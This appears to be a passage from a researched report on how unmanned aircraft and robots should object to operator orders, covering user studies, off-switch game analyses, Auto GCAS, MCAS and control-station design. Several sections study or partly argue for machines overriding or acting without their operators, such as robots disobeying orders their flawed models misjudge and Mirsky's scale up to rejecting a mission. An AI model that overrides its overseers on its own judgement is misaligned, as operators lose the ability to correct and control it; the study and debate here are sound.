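RADAR-X can also suggest a repair, either by finding the plan closest to the one the chief wanted or by showing which of the chief's actions conflict and asking which to drop. Similarly, an unmanned aircraft ordered to watch a farmhouse until dawn and land with a full fuel reserve could report that it has enough fuel to do only one and ask which matters more. But RADAR-X took 51 seconds to compute its explanation in the firefighting example, which is acceptable during planning but far too long during a landing.

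In a user study of this approach, 35 students each chose a plan for a simple delivery problem. The system then showed them a different plan, based on two facts the researchers had withheld. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not chosen their plan and 20 asked why it had chosen its own. Among students who received the two facts one at a time, 83 per cent accepted the system's plan, compared with 42 per cent of those who received both at once. The result supports short messages, with more detail on request. But the groups were small, and students sorted themselves into them by the question they asked, so those who asked about their own plan may have been more open to correction.

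Two explanations of equal length may not be equally good. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, people value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. "Planned speed is 155 knots" and "Aircraft will leave the pavement" might both persuade the Global Hawk's crew to hold, but the crew would learn what to change only from the first.

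### When the machine doesn't know the operator's model

The original method assumes that the machine has a complete copy of the operator's model, which no real control station has. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one solution, which is to find an explanation that works for every model the operator might plausibly hold. If the software can't determine whether the crew know about the turn, it mentions both the speed and the turn, which makes the message longer.

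Another solution is to work from what the operator says. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a user asks, for example, why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the objects the robot knows, the objects it has detected and the conditions for each action. The model then reports the first mismatch, such as a cup the robot has not seen.

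The researchers tested this on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The system was right every time when the problem was an undetected object, but only 79 per cent of the time when the robot wrongly believed that a condition for the action was unmet. Some errors came from misread labels. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a list of translations raised accuracy to 92 per cent. Aircraft software is full of such labels, and an operator would find it hard to spot a misreading behind a fluent message. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users.

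Their system also corrects a bias in the original method, which changes only the operator's model, even when the machine is mistaken. If the Fire Scout had explained its engine shutdown by the original method, it would have wrongly told the crew that the aircraft was on the ground. The wheelchair robot's user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the software changes its own record. An aircraft shouldn't accept such a correction so easily, because the operator may be wrong. It could check the reply against a second sensor before changing its record.

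Operators can have longer conversations with the machine during planning. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used several language-model agents to answer people's questions about conflicts between goals, and compared this with an interface that fills in fixed templates. Templates have an advantage in flight because engineers can check every sentence beforehand.

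### How firmly to object

Airlines have long experience with objections worded too weakly. In January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 began its take-off from Washington with ice blocking the engine pressure probes, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer remarked several times that the readings didn't look right, but he never said which reading was wrong or called for the captain to stop. The captain disagreed and continued, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people.

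Accidents like this led airlines to teach crews to challenge a decision in increasingly forceful steps. A well-known version by the airline pilot Robert Besco has four steps, whose initials spell PACE. The table applies them to a hypothetical order to descend to 3,000 feet towards a ridge.

| Step | Purpose | Message from the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Check that both sides understand the situation | "Is 3,000 feet correct for this leg?" |
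| Alert | State the problem | "Ridge ahead rises to 3,400 feet." |
| Challenge | Reject the plan and offer another | "Descent is unsafe. Recommend staying at 4,500." |
| Emergency warning | Call for immediate action | "Climb now. Ridge in 20 seconds." |

The steps suit a machine because its early evidence may be weak, and a question does little harm if the order turns out to be right. A first officer may start gently because contradicting a captain is awkward, but a machine doesn't have that difficulty. When the evidence is strong or time is short, the machine should skip the question. A question such as "Is 3,000 feet correct?" also has the same weakness as the first officer's remarks, because a confident operator can answer yes without learning about the ridge.

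Experiments on robots suggest that people judge a refusal partly by whether its tone fits the offence. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019), 58 online participants watched videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replied with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

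Participants found the robot's rebuke much too harsh for the hint. The evidence that they found its question too mild for the wallet was weaker. Only the rebuke over the hint made the robot clearly less likeable, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to choose the gentler response when in doubt.

That advice needs care in aviation, because the experiment measured how people felt about the robot and nobody had to decide whether to withdraw an order. It also concerned bad behaviour, whereas most mistaken commands are slips. A machine can still be gentle with the operator while stating the danger exactly. For example, "3,000 feet is below the ridge" avoids blame and is much harder to misread than a polite "Are you sure?"

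Some orders are both dangerous and impossible. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people which reasons a small robot should give for refusing such requests, which ranged from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at them. The results suggest that the robot should always mention that the act is wrong, and mention its physical limits only in some situations. An unmanned aircraft has a similar choice if it is too heavy to climb as high as the operator orders and the climb would take it through another aircraft's altitude. If the unmanned aircraft mentions only its weight, the operator may burn off some fuel and repeat the order.

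People seem to approve of a robot's refusal when the danger is obvious. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short stories in which a person gave a robot an unsafe command. On a seven-point scale of trust, robots that obeyed scored 2.84, those that refused out of concern for people scored 6.11, and those that refused and proposed a safer alternative scored 6.20. Since every command was unsafe, the ratings don't show how much trust a robot would lose by refusing a sound one. The participants also had no deadline to meet or plan of their own to defend, whereas an operator might.

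### The robot that built a tower

In the best-known experiments on whether people act on a robot's objection, a small humanoid robot places the last can on a red tower and shows pride in it. A participant, who believes the experiment tests speech recognition, then tells the robot to knock down towers. If the participant chooses the red one, the robot objects, "But I just built the red tower." It pleads after a second order, and kneels and sobs after a third. In Briggs and Scheutz's original version, about half of the participants who heard the protests left the red tower standing, while everyone who heard no protests had it knocked down.

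Speech is not essential to the effect. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz repeated the experiment with 42 students. For half of them, a laptop beeped and displayed the robot's words, with a sad-face symbol in place of the sobs. The red tower was left standing by 8 of the 21 students who heard the protest and 11 of the 21 who read it, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The researchers thought it more likely that speech makes people slightly more hesitant, but in their sample the students who read the protest spared the tower more often. The result is mildly encouraging for control stations, which usually display text.

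The experiments are weak evidence that operators would heed a warning about a real mistake. The order was sound, so the students who spared the tower arguably gave way to a baseless objection. They also lost very little by sparing it, since they had to knock down only one tower and there were two others.

Most of the evidence on explaining and wording objections has the same limits. It comes from students and online volunteers who looked at maps, videos and stories, or stood in a room with a small robot. None of these experiments tested how working operators with a mission to complete respond when asked to reconsider an order to an aircraft.

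### False alarms and ignored warnings

Research on alarms is closer to the work of flying an unmanned aircraft. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens (2006) ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft from one point to the next while searching for targets and watching for system failures. An imperfect automated aid also reported the failures.

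The researchers separated two ways of depending on the aid. Compliance means acting when it raises an alarm, and reliance means attending to other work while it is silent. When the aid gave false alarms, people handled system failures less well, as expected if they stop responding to alarms. When it missed failures, they did worse on their other tasks, as expected if they keep checking the gauges themselves. A later experiment with 32 students by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) found the two less distinct, because false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms also did more damage overall than misses.

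Wickens and Dixon (2007) also combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated that people perform worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70 per cent. Reliability affected performance more when people were busy, probably because they then depended on the aid more.

The 70 per cent figure refers to how often an aid is right overall, including when it is silent, so it does not apply to objections alone. The checker in the previous section would be right on about 98 per cent of all commands, yet most of its objections would be false. Because the operator mainly notices the objections, a designer should also measure what share of them are right.

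Professionals may tolerate more false alarms than students do. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that had warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45 per cent were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, and no slower to respond. They had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert. These controllers could see the traffic, so an alert took little effort to check. That is a strong argument for including the deciding fact in an objection, because an operator who can dismiss a false objection in two seconds is more likely to attend to the next one.

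The aids in these experiments raised alarms about engine faults and converging aircraft, whereas an objection questions something the operator has just decided. People may resist an objection more for that reason, or they may take it more seriously because they know how easily they make slips. We can't tell which from the alarm studies.

### Giving way to a wrong objection

An operator can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a sound order because the machine objects. An operator who always deferred to the checker above would drop more than four sound orders for every mistake corrected.

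Laboratory evidence suggests this is a real danger, especially in an emergency. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, though half had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. The simulator pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire alert behaved similarly.

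A robot's manner can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants searched an outdoor area with a robot, taking turns to examine cubes. They then solved puzzles, hearing the robot's recommended answer to each before giving their own. The researcher had warned them that the robot was still learning and might make mistakes. The paper's subtitle summarizes the finding: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". The participants never learned which answers were right. Similarly, an operator who withdraws an order after an objection seldom finds out whether the order would have worked.

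Operators can reject a wrong objection more easily if the message gives the sensor reading behind it as well as the conclusion. If the Fire Scout had refused an order to fly away from its hover, "Unsafe to manoeuvre" would have given the crew no reason to doubt it. "Not moving: radar altimeter reads 2 feet" would have been just as wrong, but a crew who had sent the helicopter to 500 feet would have known at once that the helicopter was mistaken.

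## Who decides when the operator and the machine disagree?

An operator can understand an objection and still want the aircraft to carry out the order. The Fire Scout's crew would have been right to insist on flying away from the hover, but the Global Hawk's crew would have been wrong to insist on taxiing. Designers have to decide in advance whose judgement prevails. Decision theory offers a general argument for leaving the choice to the person, but that argument depends on what the person and the machine each know and how often the person errs.

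### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to serve a person but is unsure what the person would prefer. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft's software finds a shortcut that is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The shortcut might be worth −20 because it crosses an area the operator wants to avoid. The operator knows which value is correct.

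- Taking the shortcut without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Letting a perfect operator decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, because that person blocks an action only when it is bad. They also prove that the robot gains by deferring to such a person if the action could be either good or bad.

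Real operators sometimes choose wrongly. If they do so with probability e, whether the shortcut is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 6 − 14e. That is better than doing nothing if e is below about 43 per cent, so even an operator with poor judgement is worth consulting. But this threshold falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident.

| Machine's probability that the shortcut is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Deferring is best when the operator's error rate is |
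|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | Below 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | Below 9.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never, though a perfect operator does equally well |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by asking a person. Acting without asking is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But acting without asking is dangerous when the certainty is misplaced, as it was when the Fire Scout's software accepted a height of two feet.

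In their analysis, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to defer but is less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. If an aircraft asked permission for every turn, supervisory control would save its operator little effort.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its deletion program suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

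| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which program it has. The person's best reply is then to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old program without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about the new one. So even when the machine shares the person's goals and the person reasons perfectly, they can do best when the machine sometimes acts alone.

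Garber and colleagues also show that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. This is another reason for designers to display the deciding fact, since the operator can then make the final decision without any loss. But giving the person only somewhat more information, or allowing only a few short messages, can mean that the machine defers less under the best strategy.

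A request for a decision can also carry information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket that its operator can't see. Fetching an item quickly has a payoff of 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of damage at 30 per cent, so the expected payoff is +49 and the operator would approve. Asking reduces the payoff, so a robot that expects approval anyway doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

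If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request itself is a warning and the operator stops the robot. In Tong's example, the warning only has to raise the operator's estimate of the chance of damage from 30 to more than 34 per cent. But if the robot also asked about sound shelves, its requests would soon fail to raise the estimate even that much, so frequent false objections weaken the case for leaving decisions to the operator.

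### A wrong model of the operator

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does what it estimates the person would like best. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, this robot does better than one that always obeys. It gains this advantage only by disobeying, because a robot that follows every order can't do better than the person's own judgement.

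But the machine's model of what the operator wants may be wrong. In the researchers' simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient ones. Suppose an aircraft's software accounts for fuel and time but not noise. When the operator orders a long route around a sleeping village, the software treats the detour as wasted fuel and overrides a good order.

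Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its model can explain the order. In their simulations, the trial lasted ten orders. If too many orders don't fit the model, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

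That advice is better suited to disagreements about what the operator wants than to disagreements about physical facts. Erring towards obedience would have sent the Global Hawk down the taxiway at 155 knots. A machine can reasonably defer to the operator on whether a detour is worth the fuel and be much firmer about whether an aircraft can take a turn.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

Crewed aircraft already carry software that acts against the pilot's inputs. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. Pilots crash working aircraft this way when they become disoriented or when hard manoeuvring makes them lose consciousness. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which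 an unconscious pilot cannot act on.

The software continually predicts the aircraft's path. If the predicted path hits the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The pilot can end the recovery at any time.

Engineers found that the system gave less protection if the pilot could override everything the autopilot did. In remarks reproduced by NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, the NASA engineer Mark Skoog says that a 0.3-second input from the pilot during a recovery could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. The test team therefore blocked the pilot from rolling or yawing the aircraft while the system was flying it. The pilot could still pull up harder, or cancel the recovery by using a switch on the stick or pushing the stick firmly.

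The system's designers gave it three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding collisions because pilots can turn the system off, and they would if it kept interrupting them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers worked out how late the system could act. They had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The system had to act after that point but before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground.

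Waiting also strengthens the evidence that something is wrong, because a conscious pilot who knew the ground was close would almost certainly have pulled up by then.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. The pilots also trusted it more because it was reliable, its recoveries resembled what pilots learn to do, and two arrowheads on the display moved together as a recovery approached. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use those arrowheads to fly closer to the ground. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about topics including the system's effect on behaviour.

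The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes one of those pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness in flight in May 2016. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026.

### Überlingen and the 737 MAX

On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, the collision avoidance systems aboard the two aircraft issued coordinated advisories for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed their system, and both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

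The controller didn't know what the onboard systems had advised. German investigators also found that the international rules for using these systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules now make clear that pilots should follow the onboard system's instruction even if a controller says otherwise.

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The original version used one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

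The pilots could counter each push with switches on the control column, but the software started again. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the first crew had no reason to know it existed. The second crew did use the switches that cut off the system's control of the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. An off switch is of little use if the person still can't recover after using it. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, limits MCAS to one push per event and ensures pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

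| | Auto GCAS | Überlingen | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the machine's action or advice | Predicted path and terrain | Positions of both aircraft | One sensor reading |
| How the person could reject it | Cancel the recovery with one action | Ignore the advice | Counter each push or cut the power |
| What people knew about it | Pilots trained with it and saw it approaching | The controller couldn't see its advice | Boeing left it out of the manuals |

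Auto GCAS and MCAS both moved the controls without the pilot's approval, so their level of authority doesn't explain why Auto GCAS saved lives and MCAS led to deaths. Auto GCAS acts only when almost any pilot would want it to, and it is easy to stop. MCAS relied on data that a single fault could corrupt, and it kept acting after the pilots resisted. At Überlingen, the machine's advice was sound, but pilots had no common rule for whether to follow it or the controller. Three cases are too few to prove which of these differences mattered most, though Boeing's changes to MCAS address several of them.

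The F-16's solution would need some changes for unmanned aircraft. An F-16 pilot almost never wants to hit the ground, but a remote operator might deliberately crash a failing aircraft in a field to keep it away from houses. Because of the satellite delay, the operator would also have to disable the protection before the final seconds.

### Who acts first

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested the effect of letting an automated pilot avoid danger on its own. In a flight simulator, 28 people played analysts who had to identify ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. Enemy ships had danger zones around them. One version of the pilot followed a fixed search pattern unless the analyst redirected it, so the analyst had to keep it out of the zones. The other version avoided the zones by itself.

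The avoidance software used a control barrier function, which limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary. In a simple version, with d as the distance to the edge of a danger zone, the rule is:

rate of change of d ≥ −αd

Suppose α is 0.05 per second and the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second. Two kilometres from the edge, it may fly straight at the zone. At one kilometre, it may approach it at no more than 50 metres per second, so it has to turn at least 60 degrees away from the direct line. At the edge, it may not get any closer. The software chooses the command that satisfies the rule and is nearest to the one it would otherwise have followed.

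Automatic avoidance reduced damage when there were many ships, though missions took longer. But when danger zones hemmed the aircraft in, the software sometimes found no command that satisfied the rule. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew into a zone unless the analyst noticed and rerouted it.

Participants' awareness of the situation may also have suffered. When there were many ships, 70.3 per cent correctly answered a question about the situation after flying with the simpler pilot, compared with 44.4 per cent after flying with the one that avoided danger. But in one condition the researchers asked how many enemy ships had appeared, and in the other they asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, so the second question may have been harder.

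Who acts first also matters when the operator can change every decision. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had participants supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft looking for a safe route for a convoy. The software photographed possible targets, and either the participant or the software classified each as friendly, neutral or enemy. The software's classifications were right about 92 per cent of the time. The analysis covers 41 people, each of whom tried all four arrangements.

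| Arrangement | What the software did | What the participant did | Chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Photographed the target | Classified it | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | Also suggested a classification | Classified it | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | Selected a classification | Confirmed or changed it | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | Classified the target and filed it as solved | Could review and change it | 2 of 41 |

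Participants identified more targets correctly, with less stress and a lower workload, under consent and veto than under the other two arrangements. But under veto they left the most classification errors uncorrected and found the fewest targets that the software had missed. There were too few wrong routes to rank the arrangements on that measure.

Under veto, the software's decision stood even if the participant had not checked it. With Auto GCAS, a pilot's failure to respond is strong evidence of trouble because the ground is seconds away, but when a busy supervisor leaves a label unchanged, that is weak evidence of agreement. Veto therefore suits decisions that someone can correct later, while consent is safer for irreversible ones.

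### How far may a machine disobey?

Mirsky argues that the form of a machine's disobedience should match its level of autonomy. The table gives Mirsky's scale, with invented examples for unmanned aircraft.

| Level of autonomy | Form of disobedience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None, though a fault may look like disobedience | A jammed control surface keeps the aircraft from turning |
| 1: support | Offers a correction that the person may reject | The control station suggests a different waypoint |
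| 2: occasional | Ignores an instruction | The aircraft doesn't descend towards a ridge |
| 3: limited | Takes control from the person for a time | The aircraft pulls out of a dive that the operator is steering |
| 4: full, within constraints | Breaks a constraint | The aircraft leaves its assigned area to avoid a collision |
| 5: full | Rejects its mission | The aircraft abandons a patrol and starts another task |

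Mirsky finds examples of disobedience up to level 3, mostly in navigation, where goals and rules are fairly clear. Level 4 and above would require a machine to weigh conflicting goals in ways that Mirsky considers beyond current systems. Mirsky also warns that someone could trick a machine that can disobey into ignoring its own safeguards. Research should therefore begin with machines that fully share their users' goals and have clearly defined limits, and human designers should keep ultimate control.

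The scale describes how much authority a machine takes, not whether it should take it. Auto GCAS and the original MCAS would both belong around level 3. Control by the designers also does little to help an operator who disagrees with the aircraft mid-flight.

Slavkovik and colleagues ask when a user should be able to override a machine's refusal. Their answer depends on the reason for it.

| Why the machine refuses | Can the user override the refusal? |
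|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| The task endangers the user | Yes |
| The task endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| The task would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user would have to show they have the authority and accept liability for the result. The reasoning is that people may accept risks for themselves but not on behalf of bystanders.

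This division works less well for unmanned aircraft. The operator is usually far from danger, so most safety refusals would protect other people, and the operator could not override them even if the machine was wrong about the danger. For example, an aircraft might refuse to leave its altitude because a faulty sensor reports traffic below, while the operator can see on radar that the real traffic is coming straight at it. Forbidding an override would then endanger the people the rule is meant to protect. Letting the operator override such refusals after seeing the evidence would be safer, except when the machine has independent confirmation of the danger and there is no time to wait.

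### Authority without control

Others argue that the person responsible for the result must always make the final decision. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) states that users are responsible for a system's outputs and so "must be able to take full control" of the system. It adds that automation should not unduly influence people's judgement, which would in practice let the machine decide even though the person formally had the authority.

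Similarly, section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may also break the flight rules as far as necessary. Software that refused every order to break a rule could therefore block an action the law allows.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A weapon system must also keep its engagements within limits of time, place and circumstance that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This requirement doesn't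 authorize the system to choose a different target that it calculates would serve the mission better.

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argues that automation separates authority from responsibility. A pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome", Pritchett says in Aerospace America (2026). The automation can then act while the pilot has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over at once when one occurs. Pritchett wants automation to announce what it is doing, recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask for help. The automated pilot that flew into danger zones without a warning did not meet that standard.

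A legal right to the last word is also useless to an operator who learns of a decision too late to change it. If an aircraft has half a second to avoid a collision, its remote operator can only exercise authority in advance, by choosing what the aircraft may do on its own and under what conditions. It is fair to hold the operator responsible if they understood those settings and could change them. If the manufacturer fixed the settings and left them out of the manual, as Boeing did with MCAS, the manufacturer should bear much of the responsibility.

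## How can the control station, procedures and training be designed to catch mistakes?

Operators can take responsibility for an aircraft's settings only if the control station shows them what those settings are, and on many early unmanned aircraft it did not. In a 2004 review of unmanned aircraft accidents, Williams concluded that most of the problems with alarms, displays and procedures involved poor information about commanded status, meaning the orders an aircraft holds and will act on. On most of these aircraft, the operator's task is to issue commands and verify that the aircraft accepts and follows them. Williams argued that designers should build the station around that task.

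### Showing the order as well as the result

Williams wanted every taxi order to come with its intended speed, which the Global Hawk's crew needed to know before the aircraft moved. Operators also need the actual values, because an aircraft can fail to carry out a correct order properly. One remote pilot, quoted in NASA slides, noticed that an aircraft had gone 300 feet past its commanded altitude. Software that compares the commanded and actual altitudes could alert the pilot much sooner.

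An Army Hunter crashed because its crew could not see that the autopilot was off. A maintenance worker had switched it off for routine work and forgotten to turn it back on. The external pilot flew the takeoff manually, so the problem did not show. The pilot in the control station then took over, using knobs for heading, altitude and airspeed that normally work through the autopilot. Williams reports that this pilot did not expect the autopilot to be off, failed to notice the descent and could not recover the aircraft.

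Designers can also reduce the information a display has to show by avoiding modes, which are settings that change what a control does. At Nogales, for example, the choice of console changed what the lever did. Pilots of automated aircraft often lose track of the mode, so in 2007 Williams recommended control stations without modes. Such stations would probably need more separate controls.

### Guarding commands and letting them expire

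An Air Force review by Anthony Tvaryanas, which Williams summarised in 2004, found interface problems in 89 per cent of Predator accidents. One was that critical commands were unprotected, so a pilot could erase an aircraft's memory in flight.

The right safeguard against a mistaken command depends on whether the command is ever useful in the air. Nobody needs to erase the memory during a flight, so the software can block that command until the aircraft has landed. Stopping the engine may be right in a fire, so the software should ask for confirmation instead of blocking it. But if a station asks for confirmation 50 times a flight, the crew will soon confirm without reading. Designers should keep confirmations for the few commands that could destroy the aircraft, and each message should state the command's effect, such as "Stop engine of aircraft 2, now at 900 feet?"

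That wording would also have revealed the old engine-stop command that brought down the second Shadow. A more direct remedy is to attach an aircraft's identity and an expiry time to each command. The second Shadow would then have rejected the command because it was meant for another aircraft and had expired. However, a command the aircraft still needs may expire on a slow link, so the station has to alert the operator when that happens.

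According to a document from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, international security standards for the radio link to remotely piloted aircraft include a related protection called "anti-replay", which prevents an attacker from recording a valid command and sending it again. This would not necessarily have saved the Shadow, because the engine-stop command came from a legitimate station and had never reached an aircraft before.

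Stored plans go out of date too. In another pilot's report from the NASA slides, a crew began a flight with a valid lost-link routine (the plan the aircraft follows if it loses contact) but did not update it. If the link had failed at one point in the flight, the routine would have sent the aircraft through terrain on the way to its next waypoint. The link held, and the error was discovered when the next crew took over.

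### Matching two stations before a handover

In most of the handover accidents that Williams reviewed in 2006, the receiving crew did not know the system's settings. Williams proposed displaying every critical setting during the transfer, or "yoking" the two stations so that the receiving station's settings automatically match the sender's. The stations could exchange the settings directly or through the aircraft's data link. A physical lever like the one at Nogales would need a motor to move it, or software that blocks the transfer until someone moves the lever to match the sender's setting.

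Yoking would also save work at a busy moment. Helios, a solar-powered NASA aircraft, broke up in turbulence in June 2003. The accident report, which Williams quotes, describes a pilot who was "progressively becoming task-saturated" about ten minutes before the breakup, partly because a handover was approaching.

However, yoking also copies wrong settings. The new crew caught the outdated lost-link routine because they checked it for themselves, and an automatic transfer without notice would have given them less reason to look. A safer arrangement would match ordinary settings automatically but require the new crew to read the few that could destroy the aircraft if wrong, including the lost-link routine.

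### From recommendations to standards

Williams derived these measures from accidents but did not test them. Some of them hardly needed new research. Hobbs and Shively suggest in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* that existing regulations or cockpit design principles could have prevented some of the interface problems on unmanned aircraft.

After the Nogales crash, the NTSB issued 22 safety recommendations (AIN, 2007). The board also found that the pilot's console had no equivalent of a cockpit voice recorder. According to AviationPros' *NTSB Cites Wide Range of Safety Issues in First Investigation*, the board wanted to require recording of the pilots' conversations, including telephone calls. Recordings don't prevent a mistake as it happens, but investigators can learn from them what the crew believed at the time, which they can't learn from the station's data.

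Much later, ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, adopted standards that require operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights to hold a special certificate. The standards would apply from November 26, 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Freight News reported that certification requirements for the control stations would apply from the same date. Certification lets a regulator examine guards, alarms and handovers before a station enters service, but a certificate alone doesn't show which of Williams's measures the station has. ICAO's standards govern civil aviation, whereas most of the accidents behind Williams's proposals were military.

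ASSURE's *Human Factors Considerations of UAS Procedures and Control Stations* recommends four minimum procedures for pilots and 46 for operations, based on what operators already do. They apply to single-engine aircraft flying beyond the pilot's sight. These are sensible practices recommended for possible future rules, but the recommendations don't show which ones prevent accidents.

### Previewing an order and rehearsing a plan

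A read-back is more useful when it says what an order will do as well as repeating it. The crew can judge an order from "Taxi at 155 knots, then turn left", whereas "Taxi, waypoint 12 to 13" only repeats what was sent. Some control stations also let the operator preview a whole task.

In a NASA simulation of wildfire mapping, ten certified drone pilots each managed four small drones. The emergencies were a failing battery on one drone and bad weather affecting all four. Pilots could preview and change a play, such as sending an aircraft back to base, before running it. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested whether a software assistant would help them further. The assistant scored the risk to the mission from 0 to 100 and suggested a play when the score reached 50. Pilots could type "why" for an explanation.

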